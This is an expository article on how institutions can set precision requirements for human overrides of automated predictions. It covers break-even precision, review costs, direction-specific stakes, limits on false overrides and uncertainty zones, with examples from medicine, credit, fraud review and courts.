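# Setting precision requirements for human overrides of automated predictions

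## What an override is and how its effects are counted

Many institutions have a computer system predict something about a case before a person decides it. A court gets an estimate of whether a defendant will come back for trial, a bank gets a forecast of whether an applicant will repay, and a doctor who types a prescription gets a warning that the drug may harm the patient. The automated prediction is the system's output before any person changes it. Staff can usually replace it with their own answer, which is called an override. An override rule (or override policy) states which cases people may override, who may do so, on what grounds and with whose approval. The European Union's AI Act makes this power part of human oversight, requiring that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

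An override can correct a wrong prediction or replace a correct one with a wrong one. Override precision is the share of all overrides that replace a wrong prediction with a correct one, and a precision requirement sets a minimum for that share. Before an institution can choose the minimum, it has to know what the system's prediction means, which human decisions count as overrides, and how each override changes the number of correct answers.

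### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most of these systems are classifiers, which sort cases under labels such as "will repay" and "will default". A classifier usually computes a score first, often between 0 and 1, and derives the label from it. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the user guide to the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, illustrates the two steps with estimating the chance of rain tomorrow and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. A case receives the positive label if its score is above a cutoff called the decision threshold. "Positive" means only that the system predicts the outcome it looks for. The library's default cutoff is 0.5, which the guide describes as a poor choice for most uses. Doctors who look for tumours would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer, so they may want a much lower cutoff. In the guide's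 insurance example, the best cutoff is about 0.02.

A score is easiest to use when it is calibrated, meaning it matches the frequency of the outcome. Among cases that a well-calibrated classifier scores near 0.8, about 80% turn out positive, according to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*. To check calibration, an analyst groups past cases by score and compares each group's average score with the fraction that proved positive. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated. Random forests, which average the output of many decision trees, seldom give scores close to 0 or 1 even when the evidence warrants them, while naive Bayes tends to push scores toward 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 from an uncalibrated system may therefore correspond to a probability quite different from 95%.

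Even a perfectly calibrated system can make errors that a reviewer might correct. If the system gives 100 cases a score of 0.8 and labels them all positive, about 20 of those labels are wrong. No one can identify those 20 from the score alone, but a reviewer who knows more about the individual cases might be able to.

The threshold also affects what it means for an override to be right. Suppose an insurer uses a cutoff of 0.02 and a calibrated system scores a claim at 0.05. The claim gets a positive label, although 19 in 20 such claims will prove negative. A reviewer who overturned every such label would nearly always be correct, but would defeat the purpose of the low cutoff, which the insurer chose because missing a positive claim costs it far more than flagging a negative one. Counting correct answers treats these errors alike, so it is only a starting point.

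### What counts as an override

An override changes a prediction that would otherwise stand. Much of the research on people working with AI studies a different arrangement, in which the person decides and the system advises. The usual experimental design is the judge-advisor system. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, the participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's prediction, and then makes a final one. Researchers compare the participant's two predictions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines underreliance as keeping one's own wrong answer when the AI's is correct, and overreliance as giving up one's own correct answer for a wrong one from the AI.

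The effect of advice is counted from people's own judgments and the effect of overrides from the AI's predictions, so the two counts can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI's answers in view. Over 1,300 readings, the clinicians corrected 384 of their first errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 64% to 90%. But the AI alone was right 95% of the time, so the clinicians' departures from its answers lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Where a clinician had first disagreed with the AI and then declined to follow it, the final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of 104 cases.

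Both comparisons have limitations. All the clinicians worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement may come from learning or memory. Of the 46 diagnoses that changed from correct to incorrect, 33 had initially agreed with the AI, and Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the readers' own inconsistency. The study also left out images on which two annotating specialists disagreed, which may make both the AI and the clinicians look more accurate than they are. The gap between the two baselines is still large enough to matter. A hospital deciding whether to let doctors overrule this AI learns little from the 384 corrected errors, because accepting every AI answer would have corrected more.

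When a system leaves a case to a reviewer, the reviewer's decision is not an override, because the system has made no prediction that would otherwise stand. In selective prediction, as *READY or Not* (2026) explains, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest; in learning to defer, a model chooses between predicting and passing the case to another decision-maker. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, give a simple version with two cutoffs. The system assigns the negative label below the lower cutoff and the positive label above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a reviewer.

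Records should distinguish overrides from cases that the system itself refers to a person. In an eye-screening workflow proposed in *MultiRetNet*, a clinician who rejects the system's grade enters a replacement and a reason code, such as low image quality, while cases on which the system has low confidence go automatically to a senior reviewer or for a second opinion. The distinction is less clear when a system flags a case as uncertain but still shows a provisional label. Changing that label is an override if the label would take effect by default, and some rules allow overrides only in these uncertain cases.

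Cases are hardest to classify when a person accepts the system's prediction but does not follow its recommendation. For example, a doctor may agree that a patient is at high risk but not start the suggested drug that day. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations into five types by the source of the disagreement. Most of its examples concern SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drug that guidelines recommend for certain patients with heart failure.

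| Type of override | Source of the disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not have | The patient admits to not taking a medicine listed in the chart |
| Judgment | Clinician and system have the same information, and the clinician reaches another conclusion | An experienced internist declines the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 |
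| Workflow | The clinician agrees in principle but lacks time, staff or tools | No time to counsel the patient in this visit; will do it next week |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient elsewhere |

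On these definitions, only context and judgment overrides involve disagreement with the recommendation itself. A workflow override changes the action without disputing the recommendation, and much the same is true of protocol and capability overrides. It is a mistake to score these overrides as right or wrong about the prediction, and doing so can cause harm when a system learns from its overrides. Singh and colleagues call this problem suppression bias. In their hypothetical example, 35 of 50 primary-care doctors decline to start a drug because they doubt their own skill, and a system that counts each refusal as evidence against the treatment stops recommending a treatment that works.

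The taxonomy is a proposal that grew out of a single deployment, and its authors have not yet reported tests of its predictions. They acknowledge a practical weakness, which is that nobody observes the type of an override directly. An analyst has to infer it from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, how colleagues respond to the same recommendation, and any reason the clinician entered.

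The reasons people enter for overrides can be close to worthless. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one year at an American hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The most common reason, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which taken literally means the prescriber accepted the warning and would be more careful because of it. Only 0.4% chose "Allergy information not correct". These choices are weak evidence that prescribers believed the alerts. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they see so many false alarms that they often click a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past the screen.

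The mix of reasons was different for an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These users were postponing a decision, so their overrides don't show whether the alert was correct. For similar reasons, *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a proposed design for hospital AI systems, warns that override rates alone cannot identify error. Somebody has to check in each case whether the person changed the prediction and whether the prediction was wrong.

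### Right, false and neutral overrides

Once the correct answer to every case is known, each override can be classed as right, false or neutral. A right override replaces a wrong prediction with a correct one. A false override replaces a correct prediction with a wrong one. A neutral override replaces one wrong answer with another, which is possible only with three or more labels. If the only labels are "will repay" and "will default", one must be right when the other is wrong.

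The effect on accuracy follows at once. Let there be *N* cases, of which the system predicts *C* correctly, and let people make *R* right overrides and *F* false ones. Every right override adds one correct answer to the total and every false override removes one. Neutral overrides leave the total alone. The number of correct final answers is therefore *C* + *R* − *F*, and

change in accuracy = (*C* + *R* − *F*)/*N* − *C*/*N* = (*R* − *F*)/*N*.

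Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, state this identity, with "rescues" for right overrides and "regressions" for false ones. They also write it in a second form. If *O* is the number of all overrides, neutral ones included, then

change in accuracy = (*O*/*N*) × (*R*/*O* − *F*/*O*).

The first factor is the override rate, the share of all cases that people override. The second is override precision minus the share of overrides that are false. Overrides will barely change accuracy if they are rare, even when they are very good. The same is true of frequent overrides if about as many are false as right.

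In Ma and Zhang's own experiments, machines made both the predictions and the overrides. A language model answered 150 competition-mathematics questions by majority vote among 16 attempts, and a second procedure overrode the vote when enough of eight new attempts agreed on a different answer. In one version, the new attempts were computer programs written by the model and then executed. When five of the eight had to agree, the procedure made 2.81 right and 0.67 false overrides per 100 cases. When six had to agree, it made 2.59 right overrides and no false ones. Accuracy rose by 2.15 percentage points under the looser rule and by 2.59 under the stricter one, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the looser rule replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

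The same argument applies to people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends evaluating responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately, because a display that helps with one may not help with the other. In one of its tasks, participants who read explanations from a language model often agreed with the AI's correct predictions but corrected its errors least often. The differences between displays were not statistically significant, so the result supports measuring both responses but is not evidence against explanations.

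When there are more than two labels, an override can be neutral, so subtracting override precision from 100% doesn't always give the share of overrides that were false. *UTS at PsyDefDetect* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a system that sorts remarks from emotional-support conversations under nine labels for psychological defence mechanisms. A second set of models overrode 16 of the system's 472 predictions. Nine of the overrides were right, four were false and three were neutral. The identity gives (9 − 4)/472, or 1.1 percentage points, which matches the reported rise in accuracy from 66.3% to 67.4%. Override precision was 9/16, or 56%, but only 4/16, or 25%, of the overrides were false.

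Their example also shows that the identity holds only for plain accuracy. The competition they had entered used a score that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The 16 overrides raised that score by 2.4 points, but a version with 75 overrides scored lower than the system with none.

### One set of overrides, several percentages

An invented example with two labels makes the measures easy to compare. A system predicts 10,000 cases and gets 9,000 right. Reviewers override 500 of the predictions, correctly in 300 cases and wrongly in 200.

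| | Reviewers leave the prediction | Reviewers override it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | 8,800 | 200 | 9,000 |
| Prediction wrong | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

After the overrides, 8,800 + 300 = 9,100 answers are correct, so accuracy has risen from 90% to 91%. The identity gives the same gain of (300 − 200)/10,000, or one percentage point. Of the 900 remaining errors, 700 are system errors that the reviewers missed and 200 are errors that the reviewers introduced.

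The table yields at least five percentages, each of which somebody might quote as a measure of how well the reviewers are doing.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 500 / 10,000 | 5% |
| Override precision | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| Share of overrides that are false | 200 / 500 | 40% |
| Share of the system's errors that reviewers correct | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| False override rate (share of correct predictions that reviewers overturn) | 200 / 9,000 | 2.2% |

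The same 200 false overrides make up 40% of all overrides but only 2.2% of correct predictions, so the first figure makes the reviewers look much worse than the second. The percentages differ so much because the system is usually right. With 9,000 correct predictions and only 1,000 wrong ones, even a reviewer who seldom overturns a correct prediction will produce a fair number of false overrides.

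Different figures matter to different people. The false override rate matters to a loan applicant whom the system has correctly judged creditworthy, because it is the chance that staff will overturn a correct prediction. A manager who approves overrides cares about precision, because staff have already chosen to override every case the manager reviews.

Weather forecasters have had the same trouble with two easily confused measures of warnings. The false alarm ratio divides false alarms by all alarms given, and the false alarm rate divides them by all occasions on which the event did not occur. A 2009 corrigendum in *Weather and Forecasting*, headed "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", clarifies two points in an earlier paper by the same authors, including that it had reversed the standard layout of the two-by-two table. Terms for overrides are not settled either. Ma and Zhang's "regression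 rate" divides false overrides by all overrides, so in the invented example it would be 40%, eighteen times the false override rate.

A written requirement therefore has to specify the denominator. Suppose a policy limits false overrides to 5%. The reviewers in the example made 200 false overrides out of 500. If the limit is 5% of overrides, they are allowed only 25 and far exceed it. If it is 5% of correct predictions, they are allowed 450 and comply easily. Under the second limit, they could make 450 false overrides alongside the same 300 right ones and still comply, even though accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.5%.

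## How precise overrides must be

In the invented example, reviewers made 300 correct overrides and 200 incorrect ones, a precision of 60%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much good a correct override does and how much harm an incorrect one does. An institution that can estimate the ratio of the two, even roughly, can work out the lowest precision at which overriding is worthwhile.

### Break-even precision

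Let *b* be the benefit of a right override and *h* the harm of a false one, compared in both cases with letting the automated prediction stand. If a share *p* of overrides are right and the rest are false, the average override gains *pb* and loses (1 − *p*)*h*. Overriding pays when the gain is larger, which happens when

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. It is 50% when the benefit of a right override equals the harm of a false one, because right overrides then only have to outnumber false ones. It falls to 25% if the benefit is three times the harm, and rises to 75% if the harm is three times the benefit. The reviewers' overrides in the example have a net benefit as long as the harm of a false override is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one.

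The same formula has long existed in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease when no further test is available. If treating a sick patient brings a net benefit *B* and treating a healthy one brings a net harm *H*, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which equals *H*/(*H* + *B*).

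Only the ratio of *b* to *h* matters, so any unit will do if both use the same one. Measuring both against the result of letting the prediction stand matters more, because it is easy to mix baselines. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, finds this mistake in a published set of German loan data, which assigns a cost of 5 to approving an applicant who defaults, 1 to rejecting an applicant who would have repaid, and 0 to any correct decision. But the bank has the same money after rejecting an applicant whether or not that applicant would have repaid, so the two costs of rejection should be equal. The bank can avoid this mistake by comparing each override with the decision it replaces. Approving an applicant whom the system rejected then gains 1 if the applicant repays and loses 5 if not, so these overrides must be right more than 5/6 of the time, or about 83%.

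People can fall well short of such figures. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice was right on 75% of trials, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Their precision was therefore below one third, at best a little above the 25% that overriding at random would have produced. Automated overrides can do worse. One rule in *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?* (2026) replaced 234 of 1,440 choices between two ways of carrying out a physical task, and 188 of the replacements turned a correct choice into an error, so at most 46 of the overrides, or 20%, were right. The rule would be beneficial overall only if the benefit of a right override were more than four times the harm of a false one.

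Even when the average precision of overrides is above break-even, some kinds of override can also fall below it. Suppose that in 300 of the 500 overrides in the running example, the reviewer had a document that the system lacked, and that 240 of these (80%) were right. The other 200 were based on a general impression, and only 60 of them (30%) were right. With equal stakes, forbidding the second kind would raise the net gain from 100 correct answers to 180. So it makes sense to apply the break-even figure separately to each kind of override that the institution can recognize in advance.

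### Adding the cost of review

Reviewers have to look at many cases that they end up leaving alone, and the overrides have to pay for that time. If a review costs *c* and reviewers examine *m* cases for every override they make, each override carries a review cost of *mc*, and break-even precision becomes

(*h* + *mc*)/(*h* + *b*).

In the running example, reviewers examine all 10,000 cases to make 500 overrides, or 20 cases per override. Suppose the stakes are equal and each review costs 1% of what a right override gains. Break-even precision rises from 50% to 60%, so the reviewers only just cover their own cost. At 2% per review, they would need 70%. If the review cost per override, *mc*, exceeds the gain from a right override, *b*, break-even passes 100%, and even perfect overrides are not worth the search. If the reviewers could find the same 500 overrides among 2,000 well-chosen cases,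 a review cost of 1% would raise break-even only to 52%. This is one reason to confine review to cases where the system is unsure.

An institution that already knows how precise its overrides are can instead calculate the most it should pay for a review. In the example, with equal stakes, this is again 1% of the benefit of a right override, because 10,000 reviews produce a net gain of 100 correct answers. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses this approach to compare automating some transactions with reviewing all of them. Its formula adds the savings from fewer reviews to the value of blocking fraud that reviewers would have missed. It then subtracts the losses from approving fraud that reviewers would have caught and the cost to legitimate customers whom the system blocks. Setting the total to zero gives the review cost at which the two arrangements do equally well.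 *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar figure for sending ambiguous cases to experts.

The accuracy of such calculations depends on their assumptions about the reviewers. A proof in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) assumes that manual review has a fixed cost per patient and never errs. Every override would then be right, and only the cost of review would need to be considered. With real reviewers, the harm from false overrides may well exceed the cost of the reviewers' time.

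### Each direction needs its own figure

In a task with two labels, people can override a prediction in either direction, and a wrong override is usually more harmful in one direction than in the other. For example, a missed fraud might cost a bank nine times as much as a false alarm.

| Override | Gain if right | Loss if false | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a case that the system flagged | 1 (avoids a false alarm) | 9 (misses a fraud) | 90% |
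| Flag a case that the system cleared | 9 (catches a fraud) | 1 (raises a false alarm) | 10% |

The two figures always add up to 100%, because changing direction swaps *b* and *h*.

Judging both directions by a single precision figure can therefore favor the worse overrides. Suppose the 500 overrides in the running example are 250 clearings, of which 200 are right, and 250 flaggings, of which 100 are right. The clearings have 80% precision and the flaggings 40%, but measured in false alarms, the clearings gain 200 and lose 450, while the flaggings gain 900 and lose 150. The bank should keep the flaggings and stop or tighten the clearings.

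An institution that chose its decision threshold carefully has already set the precision its overrides need. If the system is calibrated and the threshold minimizes expected cost, overrides that flag cases break even when their precision equals the threshold, and overrides that clear cases break even at one minus the threshold. An insurer with a cutoff of 0.02, for example, treats a missed claim as 49 times as bad as a needless flag, so its decisions to clear flagged claims must be right at least 98% of the time. Clearing every claim scored at 0.05 would be right only 95% of the time.

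The stakes can also vary with the size of a case. In Elkan's credit-card example, approving a legitimate transaction earns the bank 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. On these figures, a clerk who approves refused transactions needs to be right about 66% of the time for $20 purchases and 96% of the time for $1,000 purchases.

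Some banks' rules treat upgrades and downgrades differently. In *Bounds for rating override rates*, Tasche (2012) lists a downgrade-only rule among the usual restrictions on changing a borrower's credit rating, and attributes it to a wish to be conservative. Such a rule makes sense if overrating a borrower costs far more than underrating one and nobody expects upgrades to reach the high precision they would need. It also blocks any good upgrades.

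Reviewers may also differ in how well they correct overestimates and underestimates. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-protection hotline where staff sometimes saw miscalculated risk scores. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, staff sent the case for investigation as often as they did cases displayed as mandatory. This is good evidence that they could catch underestimates, but little evidence of how well they would clear families whom the system had rated too high.

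### Working back from a limit on false overrides

Many institutions would rather limit false overrides than estimate *b* and *h*. With two labels, the limit implies a precision. If a policy allows *A* false overrides and reviewers make *O* overrides in all, precision must be at least

1 − *A*/*O*.

Suppose the policy in the running example limits the false override rate to 1%. The system made 9,000 correct predictions, so reviewers may wrongly overturn at most 90 of them. If they make 500 overrides, at least 410 must be right, which requires a precision of 82%. Their actual precision is 60%, far below that requirement.

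The requirement depends heavily on how often people override.

| Overrides | Precision needed to keep false overrides to 90 |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0% |
| 180 | 50% |
| 225 | 60% |
| 500 | 82% |
| 900 | 90% |

Reviewers who make 90 overrides could get every one wrong and still comply with the limit. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that a cap on harm across all cases has the same loophole for automated corrections, since every correction can be harmful if corrections are rare enough. In its own tests, 17–32% of the corrections did more harm than the set tolerance allowed, though on average the corrections helped. A sound policy therefore requires either the precision implied by the limit or the break-even precision, whichever is higher. With equal stakes, the break-even precision is higher when reviewers make fewer than 180 overrides.

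Strict limits also reduce accuracy. If the reviewers cannot raise their precision above 60%, they can comply only by cutting their overrides to 225. That would leave 135 right and 90 false, a net gain of 45 correct answers, down from 100. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) found a similar trade-off in systems that require people to choose from a shortlist of answers. The designer can limit how often the shortlist causes errors that people would not have made alone, but doing so lowers accuracy.

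A limit on one kind of error also implies a judgment about how bad that error is compared with the other. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses a fraud-detection task in which the goal is usually to catch as many fraudulent bank-account applications as possible while rejecting no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The method needed explicit costs, so the paper converts this goal into a cost ratio of 0.057, which means that a missed fraud counts about 17.5 times as much as a false alarm. At that ratio, overrides that clear a flagged application need about 95% precision, and overrides that flag a cleared one need about 5%. If a bank finds the 17.5 figure unreasonable, it has reason to reconsider its 5% limit.

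The number of errors the model makes limits how precise overrides can be. Tasche treats a rating model's expected error rate as an upper bound on the override rate, because reviewers who override more ratings than the model got wrong must have changed some correct ones. In the running example there are 1,000 errors, so 1,250 overrides could be at most 80% precise. An override rate above the bound shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers are overriding too much or the model is worse than expected.

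### Why precision alone is a poor target

A reviewer can meet almost any precision requirement by rarely overriding predictions. Someone who changes ten predictions a year, all of them obvious typing errors, has a precision of 100% but adds only ten correct answers, while the reviewers in the example have a precision of 60% and add 100. If managers reward precision alone, reviewers will learn to let doubtful predictions stand.

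Ma and Zhang's experiments, in which AI methods overrode a majority vote on mathematics questions, show that the precision of overrides can be a poor guide to their benefit. The table below gives the results for overrides that came from executed programs. The precision values are approximate because they are calculated from Ma and Zhang's rounded rates.

| Programs that had to agree | Overrides per 100 cases | Right | False | Override precision | Gain in accuracy (points) |
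|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 5.0 | 2.81 | 0.67 | 56% | 2.15 |
| 6 of 8 | 3.9 | 2.59 | 0 | 66% | 2.59 |
| 7 of 8 | 3.3 | 2.52 | 0 | 76% | 2.52 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.8 | 1.70 | 0 | 94% | 1.70 |

The strictest rule had by far the highest precision but the smallest gain in accuracy. Rules that required at least six programs to agree made no false overrides. Beyond that point, stricter rules raised precision only by removing neutral overrides, and they removed some right ones too. The differences in accuracy are small for 150 questions, and the rule requiring unanimity changed only eight answers.

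Stricter rules did not reliably raise precision. Ma and Zhang found that when a more accurate language model overrode a less accurate one, precision fell from 84% with seven of eight answers agreeing to 54% with all eight. The unanimous overrides involved only five distinct questions, so this drop is not evidence that unanimity is harmful. Stricter rules more clearly reduced the number of right overrides, which fell from 9.04 per 100 cases under the loosest rule to 0.52 under the strictest. With less accurate overriding models, false overrides outnumbered right ones when five or six answers had to agree, and right ones were more common when seven or eight did, but none of the changes in accuracy was distinguishable from zero.

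Overrides that comfortably pass break-even may still be a poor arrangement, because break-even compares them only with leaving the current system alone. In one test, a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, could override a small DeepSeek model when at least five of Qwen's eight answers agreed. This raised accuracy by 14 percentage points, but using Qwen's eight answers alone did about as well. When all eight had to agree, the combination was 13.6 points less accurate than Qwen alone. If the person or system making the overrides is usually more accurate than the default, it may be better to change the default.

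Measuring harm alone has the same weakness as measuring precision alone. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) makes this point about models that people can correct. A model that barely responds to corrections is seldom harmed by bad ones, but it also gains little from good ones. One remedy is to set two requirements, as *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) does for an AI that advises a person over several rounds. It limits both how often the AI drops a right answer the person had already considered and how often it fails to supply one the person had missed. An override policy could likewise set a minimum precision and a minimum share of the system's errors that reviewers must correct (30% in the running example).

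If the institution has values for *b* and *h*, it can measure the total directly as (*Rb* − *Fh*)/*N*, with *R* right and *F* false overrides among *N* cases. Unlike precision, this measure gives no credit for overrides that nobody made. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a measure of this form for predictions, the profit from true alarms minus the loss from false ones, divided by the number of cases. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* explains a version that medical researchers use, called net benefit.

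### When there are many possible answers

When there are only two labels, a reviewer who spots an error also knows the correct answer. But a reviewer choosing among many labels can be certain that a prediction is wrong without knowing which label is right. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) separate detecting errors from correcting them. They had language models answer 528 prompts about chemical compounds and materials, and a program checked the molecular formulas and other facts in the answers against scientific databases. When a check failed, the program gave the model the database value and had it answer again.

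Four rates determine the result. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong at the start, *d* the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and *r* the share of those that the model then puts right. Let *f* be the share of correct answers that the check flags by mistake, and *s* the share of those that the model then spoils. The share of wrong answers after correction is

*e*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*)*fs*.

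Correct overrides make up *edr* of all cases and false ones make up (1 − *e*)*fs*, so correction has a net benefit when *edr* × *b* exceeds (1 − *e*)*fs* × *h*. For molecular formulas, 22% of the answers were wrong at first (*e*), the check caught 82% of these (*d*), and the model repaired 97% of those (*r*). If false overrides are negligible, the error rate after correction should be *e* − *edr*, or 4.5%. The observed rate was about 4%.

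Finding the errors was harder than repairing them. Across the types of fact that Polat and colleagues studied, the check found 19% to 94% of the errors, and the models repaired 80–97% of those it flagged. Detection was lowest for formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They tried to raise it by also flagging answers that varied when the model answered the same question several times. Detection rose from 19% to about 95%, but the final answers were no more accurate. The new flags came without a database value, so the model had to guess again, and only 46% of the flagged answers ended up correct. For one model, the method flagged 94% of the answers that were already correct.

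False alarms do less damage when the correction step is good. When the researchers tested the check on stored answers about molecular formulas, only about half of its flags were justified. But a model given a database value that matches its correct answer can repeat that answer. With correction switched on, 86 answers went from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong, although some of these changes may be variation between runs. When the models criticized their own formation-energy answers without outside information, they corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 right answers to wrong ones.

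For tasks like these, the figure to compare with *h*/(*h* + *b*) is the number of right overrides divided by the total number of right and false overrides. Neutral overrides are left out because they neither help nor hurt, assuming one wrong answer is as bad as another. On this measure, the database corrections to formulas score 93% and self-criticism scores 39%. An override rule can also let any reviewer who doubts a prediction send the case on, but let only those who can support a specific alternative replace the prediction.

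### Objections to the calculation

Calculating break-even precision requires someone to weigh the two harms on one scale. The radiotherapy study that sets out Peirce's measure also says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The usual response is to infer the weights from choices that people find easier to make. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors make such judgments constantly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

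A rough range for the cost ratio is often enough. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* evaluates its model with a missed cancer weighted 2.33 to 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, uses seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, which move the decision threshold from 91% down to 10%. In the running example, people can disagree about the ratio of the harm of a false override to the benefit of a right one and still agree to allow the overrides, as long as they all put it below 1.5. The objection is strong when the plausible range extends to both sides of the break-even ratio, because people are then disagreeing about values, and more data on precision will not settle that.

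The required precision also depends on whose values are used to set it. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's own weighting in their formula, and a patient who gives the harms of a treatment twice the usual weight should accept it only at twice the probability of disease. A hospital that sets one required precision for all its doctors applies an average preference to patients who may not share it. When doctors can ask the patient, the hospital's figure is better treated as a default.

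Another concern is that overrides help some people and harm others. The 300 correct overrides do nothing for the 200 people whose correct predictions reviewers overturned. One answer, which works only if the risk is spread evenly, is that nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in, and the overrides lower everyone's chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 9%. Models trained on the data underlying *FiFAR* (2023), a data set for research on fraud review of bank account applications, tend to raise more false alarms about applicants aged 50 and over. A false alarm can leave a person without an account or credit. Human overrides could reduce such a disparity or add to it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes evidence that judges' departures from algorithmic recommendations may partly reflect racial bias.

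Setting a separate limit for each group can keep false overrides from concentrating in one of them. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 correct predictions in the running example concern older applicants. An overall limit of 1% allows 90 false overrides, and all 90 could fall on older applicants, a rate of 9%. A 1% limit for each group would allow 10 among older applicants and 80 among the rest. In a small group, however, the limit allows so few false overrides that two or three unlucky cases can decide whether the reviewers comply, so an institution needs confidence intervals before it draws conclusions.

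Finally, the calculation measures overrides only by the outcome the system predicts, but the decision may depend on other things too. The risk assessment in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. The law requires judges to weigh those risks against the burden of incarceration. A judge may accept that a defendant is likely to miss a hearing and still release her because she is the only carer for a child. If she then misses the hearing, the release counts as a false override, even though the judge never disputed the prediction.

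Part of the answer is to define *b* and *h* by what the override changes. Catching a case of heart disease that the system missed is worth only the harm that treatment can prevent, minus the harm it causes. The standard of correctness also needs care. A simple check flagged 116 errors in the models' figures for band gap, an electronic property of materials, but Polat and colleagues found that 107 of these were correct experimental values. The check had compared them with a database of computed values, which run lower. A court can take similar care by applying the precision requirement only to overrides that dispute the predicted risk and assessing the rest by the judge's stated reasons.

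## Restricting overrides to uncertain cases

The precision of overrides depends on both the reviewer and how often the system is wrong. A calibrated system is most likely to be wrong about cases it scores near 0.5. An override rule can therefore allow overrides only within an uncertain zone, a range of scores around 0.5.

### How the system's error rate affects precision

Take a task with two labels and a group of cases in which the system is wrong at a rate *e*. A reviewer overrides a share *u* of the wrong predictions and a share *v* of the correct ones. Out of *N* cases, that makes *Neu* right overrides and *N*(1 − *e*)*v* false ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

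odds that an override is right = *e*/(1 − *e*) × *u*/*v*.

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The first factor is the odds before review that the prediction is wrong. The second, *u*/*v*, is the reviewer's likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the reviewer is to override a wrong prediction than a correct one. A reviewer with a ratio of 1 cannot tell wrong predictions from correct ones, so the precision of their overrides equals the system's error rate. In the running example, reviewers override 30% of wrong predictions and 2.2% of correct ones, a ratio of 13.5. The system is wrong in one case out of ten, so the odds that an overridden prediction was wrong are 1/9 × 13.5 = 1.5, which is a precision of 60%.

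The table shows how much the error rate matters for a reviewer whose ratio is 6.

| System's error rate | Override precision at a ratio of 6 | Ratio needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 49 |
| 5% | 24% | 19 |
| 10% | 40% | 9 |
| 20% | 60% | 4 |
| 40% | 80% | 1.5 |

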